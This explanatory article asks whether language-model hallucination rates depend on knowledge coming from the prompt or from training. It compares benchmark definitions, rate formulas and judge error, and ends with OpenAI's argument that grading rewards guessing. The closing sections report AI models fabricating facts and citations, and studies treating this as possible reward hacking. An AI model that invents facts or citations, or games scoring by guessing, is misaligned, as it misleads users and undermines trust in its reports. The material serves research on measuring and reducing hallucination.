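# Whether AI hallucination rates depend on whether knowledge comes from the prompt or from training data

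## Knowledge in the training data and knowledge in the prompt

Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. A model can answer a factual question from stored knowledge or supplied knowledge. Stored knowledge, usually called parametric knowledge in research papers, is what the model can produce from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Supplied knowledge, or contextual knowledge, is information in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Models make baseless statements, usually called hallucinations, with both kinds of knowledge. Many people expect hallucinations to fade once a model can read the relevant text instead of answering from memory. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) dispute what they call a common belief that web search resolves the problem.

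An Air Canada chatbot told a customer booking a flight for a funeral that there were 90 days to claim a reduced bereavement fare. No such rule existed, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable for the chatbot's statement. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) use the case in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* to argue that methods for detecting hallucinations often miss the more basic problem that users cannot see where an answer came from. On the screen, a sentence copied from the airline's policy page looks the same as one the model made up.

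### How training stores facts

A model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. For example, "Paris" gets a high probability after "The capital of France is", so the software usually picks it. No step checks whether the text is true, so the model can produce a false date the same way it produces a true one.

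The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in a large body of text and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in this text aren't labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe training as lossy compression of the training text into the weights. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. They tested the models on sentences about the same people, worded in ways not used for those people in training, so that repeating a memorised sentence would not be enough. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each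 birthplace was. Progress then stalled for a while before they learned facts about individuals. The paper also summarises earlier work on recall, which found that an early layer gathers the tokens of a person's name, later layers work roughly like a lookup table from the name to what training has associated with it, and a final step selects the attribute that the sentence calls for.

A model's store of facts only partly resembles a lookup table. Brink and colleagues note that no single weight holds a fact and that recall emerges from patterns spread over many weights. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a model can recall a fact for one kind of question and fail to recall it for another. They followed 230 facts through the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, and tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice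 and true-or-false statements. If the model drew on one common store, a fact it could produce in one format should also have appeared in every other format the model had already mastered. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it did not. In related models, they also found small sets of components whose removal damaged recall of a fact in one format but left it largely intact in the others.

A wrong answer may be a recall failure, in which the model has stored the fact in its weights but does not produce it when asked.

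The weights also keep no usable record of where a fact came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) explains that models cannot reliably cite the sources of what they have learned because ordinary pretraining neglects attribution. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cite Pretrain* that a model can answer correctly and still invent the citation. To train models to link facts to their sources, they continued the pretraining of two small models on documents with titles attached, and added synthetic questions that led from title to fact and from fact to title.

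The other option is to search the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which searches an index of 3.2 billion documents for passages that match the output of the fully open OLMo models word for word. They warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company has the training text.

### How a model reads the prompt

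Text in the prompt works differently. It changes no weights. The model processes it while answering, and a later request that does not include it starts from nothing. (A chatbot that appears to remember a conversation is normally receiving the earlier messages again with each new one.)

A model can read its prompt because of attention, the part of the network that lets the computation at one position in the text draw on earlier positions. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that a small subset of attention units, called retrieval heads, copies needed tokens from far back in the prompt. Disabling those units sharply reduced factual accuracy on long prompts, while disabling other units did not.

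Commercial systems most often supply knowledge in the prompt through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A RAG system first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system searches the index and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. A chatbot with web search does the same with pages from the internet. RAG gives the model access to recent or private information without retraining, and gives the reader sources to check.

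A user can also skip the search and paste in a contract, an article or a set of minutes. Similarly, programmers put a software library's reference manual into the prompt so that the model writes code with functions that exist. Fan and colleagues give an example of the error this is meant to prevent, a call to `read_jsonl`, which does not exist in the Python library pandas.

Researchers call a test closed-book when the model answers without supplied text, and open-book when it has some. Models can still draw on knowledge from training in an open-book test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced facts in retrieved passages with false variants and asked the models the same questions again, to see whether the answers followed the text. Across two model families, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from stored knowledge instead, and within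 one family the share rose with model size. A citation beside a claim is therefore weak evidence that the model took the claim from the cited source.

A model's internal states differ depending on whether it draws on its training data or the prompt. Brink and colleagues built prompts that forced three small open models either to recall a name or to read it from a passage. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states distinguished the two cases with high accuracy. It could not identify which answers were correct, and models still made mistakes when they used the intended source.

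### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a claim stated as fact that neither the supplied text nor real-world facts support. Two narrower terms each apply one of these standards. A factuality error is a claim that is false about the world, whatever the prompt contains. A faithfulness error is a claim that the supplied text contradicts or does not support, even if it is true. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

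Abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing, is not a hallucination. OpenAI counts abstentions separately from accurate answers and errors, and considers errors worse than abstentions. Fan and colleagues would not call a reasoning mistake such as "1+1=3" a hallucination, because it reflects faulty inference rather than a missing or misused fact.

Outdated knowledge is harder to classify. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names the Tokyo games of 2021, which is wrong after the 2024 Paris games. *HalluLens* does not call this answer a hallucination, because it agrees with the model's training data. The definition above would count it as one if nothing in the prompt supported it, though the cause is the age of the data and the remedy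 is newer text.

This is part of a wider disagreement over what "hallucination" means. The meaning has changed as models have moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing. In machine translation, the term first meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later it came to mean false statements in general. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

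Bang and colleagues want to define hallucination by reference to a source again. They count output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with either the prompt ("intrinsic") or the training data ("extrinsic"), and they treat truth about the world as a separate matter. Fan and colleagues use a similar idea, which they call groundedness, and count a claim as a hallucination if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in the prompt support it. Both definitions are hard to apply in practice because testers can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most leading models have trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned something different from another source, so they make models cite sources for their claims and then check the citations.

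Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a position paper first posted in December 2025, start from conflict instead of support. They ask the designer of a test to state three things:

- a reference world model W, the body of facts and rules that counts as true, which may be a source article, a database or the position on a chessboard;
- a view function V, which fixes how much of W the model can see;
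- a conflict policy P, which settles which source prevails when two disagree.

For an input x and each claim c in the output, a truth function T(x, c) returns true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. In the paper's opening example, a prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, but someone who works on general question answering would not. Once the designer has declared W and P, only one of these verdicts is possible.

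That makes results easier to interpret, but it does not determine which W to choose. Liu and colleagues concede that open-ended questions have no complete reference world and that conflict policies can be subjective.

Two hard cases show that whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on the definition used. In the first, a model adds a true statement that the supplied document does not contain. Under the older summarisation standard, this is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues' definition of intrinsic hallucination also covers content that the prompt does not support, although they write elsewhere that content supported anywhere in the training data is not a hallucination. Read literally, Fan and colleagues' definition does not count the statement as a hallucination if the model learned it in training; they regard keeping to the document as a matter of following instructions.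 Under the unified definition, the statement is true if W includes the wider world. If W is only the document, the statement is "unknown", which does not count as a hallucination unless the designer also rules that whatever the document omits is false. The unified definition was intended to absorb the earlier ones, but it can therefore exclude a case that summarisation researchers counted as a hallucination.

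If a document is wrong and the model copies the error accurately, the claim is grounded because the prompt supports it. But it is also false, so it is a hallucination under OpenAI's short definition, "plausible but false statements". Under the unified definition, the answer depends on whether the document or the real world takes precedence. Huang (2026) shows in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that this is also a practical problem. Some methods reduce hallucination by boosting the words that the document makes more likely. If the document contains a wrong date, such a method can make the answer more faithful to the document but less true.

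Neither case is a hallucination under the definition at the start of this discussion. The true addition is only a faithfulness error, and the copied mistake is only a factuality error.

### One question under four conditions

Huang recommends testing on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer. Asking the question with no passage adds a fourth condition. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse. In their example, a model given no passage names the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami. For the same question, the correct passage could be a news report that names Fosse, the misleading one a faulty web page that gives the prize to Murakami, and the one that omits the answer an article about the 2022 prize, which went to Annie Ernaux.

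| Text supplied with the question | Answer: Fosse | Answer: Murakami | Answer: Ernaux | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Hallucination | Hallucination | Honest if the model cannot recall the name |
| Report naming Fosse | Correct and faithful | Hallucination | Hallucination | Unnecessary, but no hallucination |
| Article on the 2022 prize | True, but a faithfulness error | Hallucination | Hallucination | Right if the answer must come from the article |
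| Page wrongly naming Murakami | True, but a faithfulness error | Factuality error, faithful to the page | Hallucination | Cautious, no hallucination |

The report naming Fosse is what researchers call sufficient context because it contains enough information for a definite answer. A model that abstains when given this report makes no false claim, but it still fails the user.

The article on the 2022 prize covers the right topic but lacks the answer. "Ernaux" is a tempting mistake because the name appears in the article, where a careless reader checking the answer would also find it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses one of its four question types to test a related failure, in which a model makes up a value that the supplied document does not contain. "Fosse" is harder to judge because it is correct but does not come from the article. It would satisfy someone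 who only wants to know the winner, but a lawyer who asks what a particular file contains could reasonably object to an answer from outside it.

The wording of the request matters even more with the faulty page. If the user asks who won according to the page, the right answer is "Murakami", not "Fosse". Bang and colleagues give a similar example in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the model, asked where the games took place according to the document, answers Paris. They class that true answer as a hallucination. If the user simply asks who won, saying that the page names Murakami but the prize went to Fosse would be better than giving either name alone.

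## How hallucination rates are counted

Most published hallucination rates come from tests that use only one of these four conditions. Suppose a model has a rate of 60% on questions asked without any passage and 10% on summaries of news articles. The 50-point difference does not measure how much hallucination the articles removed, because the closed-book test counts factuality errors, the summarisation test counts faithfulness errors, and the two rates are calculated from different totals.

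### Four fractions with one name

Researchers and companies use "hallucination rate" for at least four fractions built from the following counts. For N short questions, a grader sorts a model's answers into C correct, W wrong, P partly correct and A abstentions. For longer output, a checker examines K claims and finds U unsupported, or reads S summaries and finds at least one unsupported claim in H of them.

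| What the rate measures | Formula | What can lower it without better knowledge or reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | W / N | More abstention |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | W / (W + P + A) | More abstention |
| Unsupported claims among all claims checked | U / K | Extra claims that are safe and obvious |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim among all summaries written | H / S | Shorter summaries, or refusing difficult articles |

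The two formulas for short answers can rank models in opposite orders. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a rate of 10% by the first formula and 100% by the second, because it never abstained. A model with 10 correct answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a rate of 45% by the first formula and 50% by the second.

The gap between the formulas grows with the length of the output. If each claim has an independent chance q of being unsupported, a summary with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, that probability is 9.6% for a summary of 10 claims and 26% for one of 30, while the rate per claim is 1% in both cases. Errors in real summaries probably cluster, which would make the increase smaller.

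Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, defines hallucination differently in two of its tests. In AA-Omniscience, models answer questions without documents, and a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. In Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal benchmark, judges check a model's work against the case documents and count the problems they find as hallucinations. A model gets no credit for a task if its work contains even one material hallucination.

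### A closed-book rate: AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure what models can recall and whether they recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer without tools, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

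The test's hallucination rate is the second formula in the table, W / (W + P + A). It measures how often a model states something wrong when it fails to give the right answer. The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, shows how much the choice of formula matters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which is its accuracy minus the 22% of questions it answered wrongly. The remaining 10% are partial answers and abstentions. The hallucination rate divides the wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, which gives 22 / 32, or about 69%. Roughly one in five of the model's answers are false, but someone who sees only the hallucination rate could easily think that two in three are.

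Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the same board, 4%. To turn this into a share of all questions, multiply it by the share not answered correctly:

W / N = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Whatever Argon's accuracy is, then, its wrong answers make up at most about 4% of all questions. Its net score is at most 46, because it is not among the top three and the third-placed model has 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means its accuracy is at most about 48% and its wrong answers make up at least 2% of all questions. So Argon gives between 2 and 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 22 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers is between 5 and 11 times Argon's, although its published hallucination rate is about 17 times Argon's.

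Argon's caution leaves at least half the questions without a correct answer. A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, since a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate (1%) on the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

The rate can also rise a lot when the number of mistakes barely changes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The extra correct and wrong answers cancelled out, so the two models had the same net score.

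Partial answers complicate the comparison further. Of those questions, Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% and answered 67.2% correctly, which leaves 26.2% that it attempted but didn't get right. Only 23.8% counted as wrong. The other 2.4% were presumably partial answers, which the formula leaves out of the numerator. Counting them as hallucinations would raise the rate from 72.6% to about 80%.

### A document-grounded rate: Vectara's leaderboard

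Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard of hallucination rates in summaries. It asks each model for short summaries of more than 7,700 articles, one at a time. In the prompt, Vectara instructs the model to use only the passage, not to infer anything and not to use its internal knowledge. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then gives each summary a consistency score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

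This is roughly the fourth formula, except that it uses HHEM's score for the whole summary instead of counting the summary's claims. One invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary may not pull the score below the threshold.

Vectara drops refused articles from the calculation and reports an answer rate beside the hallucination rate, whereas AA-Omniscience keeps abstentions in the denominator. A model could still improve its position on Vectara's leaderboard by refusing the hardest articles. If it would have failed on 10 of 100 articles, and it refuses 20 that include 6 of those failures, its rate falls from 10% to 5% (4 out of 80). Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time, which limits this effect.

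The choice of articles also has a large effect. Vectara's earlier set had 1,000 articles. In late 2025 the company moved to the larger set, which has texts of up to 32,000 tokens and a good deal of technical material, and rates were much higher. The new set is split about evenly between simple and complex articles, and models did worse on the complex ones and on longer ones. Part of the effect of length may come from how hallucinations are counted. The prompt allows a summary up to 20% of the length of the original, so a longer article leaves room for more claims, and a single unsupported claim is enough for the whole summary to count as hallucinated.

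Among the models Vectara tested at that time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

### The same models on several tests

If a strong model makes more errors in summaries than a weak one, inventing facts from memory and departing from a document may be separate tendencies. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark allows a better test of this idea because it gives the same models several kinds of task. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the benchmark has four parts. The parametric part asks closed-book questions based on facts in Wikipedia, filtered to keep those that are difficult for simple models. The search part gives models a web search tool. The grounding part requires models to answer from a long document without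 adding outside information. The fourth part asks questions about images.

The table combines results from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) with Vectara's rates. It also includes the scores Google DeepMind (2025) reported for two of the models on SimpleQA Verified, another closed-book test of short factual questions. The models are about a year old and have successors, but the comparison still shows what can be concluded from such numbers. Higher is better in the first four columns of results, and lower is better in the last.

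| Model | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS parametric | FACTS search | FACTS grounding | Vectara hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | – | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | Above 10% |

On FACTS, models with better recall don't always adhere more closely to a given document. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, closed-book accuracy rose by 13 points while the grounding score fell by 5. Grok 4 did slightly better than GPT-5 on closed-book questions but 15 points worse on grounding. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the grounding differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They also can't be due to one part of FACTS being harder than another, since each comparison is between two models on the same part.

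The difference may not lie entirely in where the knowledge comes from. The parametric part tests short facts, while the grounding part requires answers based on long documents, so a model can do badly on the grounding part for reasons other than fabrication. In the first version of the grounding test (Google DeepMind, 2024), judges first checked whether a response addressed the user's request, and they failed even accurate responses that didn't. A model that became terser or followed instructions less closely could therefore lose points without fabricating more. Similarly, Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so a model that draws a sensible conclusion from the article may receive the same mark as one that invents a number.

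Comparing scores across a row is even riskier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points higher on grounding than on the parametric part, but that gap may not come from having a document. The same model's two closed-book scores, on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS parametric, differ by almost 9 points, so changing the questions had nearly as much effect as changing the source of knowledge, the task and the questions together.

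The gap between the search and parametric columns has the same problem. GPT-5's search score is 22 points above its parametric score, but the two scores come from different questions. The search questions cover either specific details or topics that are absent from training data.

Subtracting any of these accuracy scores from 100 doesn't produce a hallucination rate either, because the remainder includes questions the model declined to answer. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's "error rate" on the search part was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That matches a fall from 36.1% to 16.2% in the share of questions not answered correctly, a measure that counts "I don't know" the same as a made-up name.

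### When the judge is wrong

All of these tests rely on other AI models for marking. A judge can miss a real hallucination, and it can flag an answer that is fine. Let p be the true hallucination rate, s the share of real hallucinations that the judge catches, and f the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A judge that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers will produce a measured rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 10%. When the true rate is 2%, the measured rate will be 6.5%, and about three quarters of the flagged answers will be false alarms. As models improve, the ranking of the best ones therefore depends more on the judge's mistakes.

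Using one judge for both conditions helps considerably. The measured difference is then (s − f) times the true difference, so in this example a real drop of 8 points appears as a drop of 6, which is the right direction but the wrong size. If each condition has a different judge, even the direction is unreliable. Suppose the true rate is 5% in both conditions. The judge above reports 8.75%, while a judge that catches just as many hallucinations but flags only 1% of sound answers reports 4.95%, creating a false benefit of almost 4 points.

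*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by Vectara's researchers, says they developed FaithJudge because current detection methods have limitations. FaithJudge is a judge model that draws on human-annotated examples of hallucinations, and it covers summaries, question answering and writing text from data.

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge model for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had chosen for its agreement with human graders. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall index, which combines many tests. Claude Fable 5's hallucination rate looks less stable. The Decoder had reported a rate of 55% and a net score of 40, which imply an accuracy of about 61%, with about 21% of all answers wrong. By September, the rate was 63.6% and the accuracy 65.4%, with 22% of answers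 wrong.

The share of wrong answers hardly moved, but the hallucination rate rose by almost 9 points, mainly because more answers counted as correct, which shrank the denominator. Artificial Analysis doesn't give a cause. A judge more willing to accept partial answers would produce this pattern, but a change in how Artificial Analysis ran the model could have done the same.

Hallucination counts also depend on what information the judge is given. In GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions using long professional documents, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the task, the answer and one marking criterion, but not the document. The judge can check whether a required figure is present, but would not reliably catch an invented figure that no criterion mentions. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness to the document.

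### What a fair comparison needs

To measure how supplying knowledge affects hallucination rates, a tester should ask the same model the same questions with and without the relevant text in the prompt, and change nothing else. Each of these conditions is harder to meet than it seems.

A comparison of a model's hallucination rates with and without a pasted document has to use the same settings in both conditions. Fable 5.1 scored 68% for accuracy in AA-Omniscience v1.1 at its maximum reasoning effort and 67% one level down. Artificial Analysis also tested it with a fallback that sends requests flagged by safety filters to other Claude models, which produced about 4% of the output across its index. If questions with a pasted document triggered the filters more often than questions alone, the other models would answer more of the questions in that condition.

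One judge should mark the open-book and closed-book answers against the same reference answers. The standard should be whether each answer is true, since closed-book answers have no source text to be faithful to. The tester can also measure faithfulness for the open-book answers.

The open-book and closed-book prompts should permit abstention in the same words. Vectara's prompt, for example, includes an exact sentence for refusing. If only the open-book prompt permitted abstention, wrong answers might fall because of that permission and not because of the text. An instruction to answer only from the passage also changes the task as well as the source of knowledge, because the model must withhold things it knows.

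A passage's length alone might affect a model's answers. The condition described earlier in which the passage omits the answer is a useful control for this if that passage is about as long as the one that contains the answer.

The same results can show hallucination rising or falling, depending on the formula. For example, a model answering 100 questions without text might get 60 right and 20 wrong, and abstain on 20. With text, it might get 90 right and 8 wrong, and abstain on 2. Wrong answers fall from 20 to 8, but AA-Omniscience's formula shows the hallucination rate rising from 50% (20 of the 40 questions not answered correctly) to 80% (8 of 10), because the text turned most abstentions into correct answers. That formula is useful for comparing how cautious models are within one condition. Wrong answers as a share of all questions, reported alongside the share of abstentions, are a better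 measure for comparing conditions.

Asking the same questions twice also shows which answers changed. A drop from 20 wrong answers to 8 could mean that the text corrected 12 and caused no new mistakes, or that it corrected 17 and caused 5 new ones. The total is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to put documents in a prompt.

Web search makes the comparison less controlled. In HALLUHARD, Fan and colleagues test models on the same questions with and without web search, but a model that searches also selects what it reads. If it finds the wrong page, or none, the test measures search quality as well as how the model uses the text.

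## Why models invent facts when they answer from memory

When a model gives a wrong answer in a closed-book test, it either never stored the fact during training or stored it but failed to recall it. The best-known theory of hallucination is mainly about facts that training could not store. More recent experiments suggest that the strongest models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers test them on, and that most of their errors on these facts are recall failures.

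### Facts that training cannot teach

DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different birthdays for the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai in three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), even though the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's paper on hallucination, which Kalai co-wrote, argues that pretraining leads to errors like these even when every statement in the training text is true.

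The argument compares writing statements with checking them. Every plausible statement that gives someone a birthday belongs either to V, the set of valid statements, or to E, the set of errors. A model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the statements in E.

Checking is a yes-or-no task that the paper calls Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in the task come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the checker. A tester accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let err_iiv be the share of statements that this procedure gets wrong. OpenAI proves that

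err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small, so a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

To prove this, suppose the procedure accepts a share *a* of all the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them with a probability of at least *a*. Suppose the procedure also rejects valid statements that make up a share *b* of the training text. If the model gives all the rejected statements about as much total probability as the training text does, that total is about *b*. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of it, since each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors account for the rest. The error rate is therefore at least about *a* + *b* − |V|/|E|, and *a* + *b* is twice err_iiv because the two halves of the task count equally.

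The term δ, which corrects for the word "about", is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining keeps this gap small because, whenever it isn't zero, the model could fit the training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model with a small gap is calibrated in a weak sense, meaning that its probabilities roughly match how often things occur. OpenAI shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training, so the bound mainly concerns base models, which have had only pretraining.

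The size of err_iiv depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling does, and models rarely misspell words, but a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, OpenAI restates the bound in terms of the singleton rate, sr, which a developer could count. It is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. This relies on an estimator devised by Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample that consists of things seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of birthday questions, asked with the same frequencies, will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model that guesses on those questions will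 be wrong 364 times out of 365.

With N training examples and |E| possible wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, |E| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%, minus δ. With 1 million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the bound falls to about 7.7%. With 10,000 examples, the result is negative, so it gives no useful bound. The popular summary, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts. OpenAI also proves that some calibrated model can get close to the bound, so the true minimum can't be much higher.

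An earlier form of the bound appeared in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or abstention. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that version by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained simple models, which choose each word from the previous word alone, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate also rose with this share in larger models fine-tuned on biographies, but the size of the effect varied too much between models to predict their hallucination rates from the bound.

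Miao and Kearns also increased the miscalibration term, δ. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about those facts and reduced hallucination by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. Worse calibration can therefore reduce false statements, as the formula implies.

The theory rests on strong assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework defines truth solely by the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones, but it assumes error-free training text and, for the singleton bound, facts with no pattern. Real text contains errors, which OpenAI expects to raise hallucination rates, but many real facts are partly guessable (a surname is a clue to a birthplace), which should lower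 them.

### What changes when the answer is in the prompt

OpenAI's theorem also covers models that respond to prompts, and the bound keeps the same form. A document in the prompt changes err_iiv, the rate at which the model misjudges whether candidate answers are correct. A model that has learned nothing about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature can't tell from memory whether Fosse or Murakami won, so err_iiv is near one half and the lower bound on its error rate is near 100%. If the prompt contains the news report naming Fosse, the model can check each name against it. If it then misjudges only 1% of candidate answers, the bound is at most 2%.

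The singleton bound does not apply when the prompt contains the answer, because the bound assumes that the answer to each question is unrelated to the answer to any other. A single rule, copying the name from the report, works for every such prompt, including those the model has never seen. Without that rule, pasted documents would be the worst case for a model, since almost every pasted contract or set of minutes is new to it.

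A lower bound near zero does not guarantee a low error rate, though. OpenAI gives the example of asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which can be answered from the prompt alone. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and answers from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went as high as 7. The paper attributes this to a poor fit between model and task, since models read tokens such as "SEE" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly. These models date from early 2025, but it is still true that a model given the text doesn't need to have learned the fact and must still process the text correctly.

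### Why grading rewards guessing

Base models may be bound to make errors, but a chatbot can abstain. In its paper, OpenAI describes a program that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI also argues that real chatbots keep guessing because of how developers and testers grade them.

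Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model therefore never lowers its score by guessing instead of abstaining, and a guess might earn the point. OpenAI looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

OpenAI proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average,

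p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and does better to abstain. At 80%, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and does better to answer. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would fit a threshold of two thirds.) The net score in AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, amounts to a penalty of 1, so it rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong.

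The same reasoning applies to models with search, because a test that counts only correct answers still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

This arithmetic shows what a model would do if training had optimised it for such scores. It doesn't show that grading is why current models guess, and OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that OpenAI names missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes without an experiment to separate their effects.

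Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions in law, medicine and science. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had only obscure ones, and a third concerned works that don't exist. Naboulsi tested three families of open models, each at four stages from base model to finished chatbot. On the questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished chatbots.

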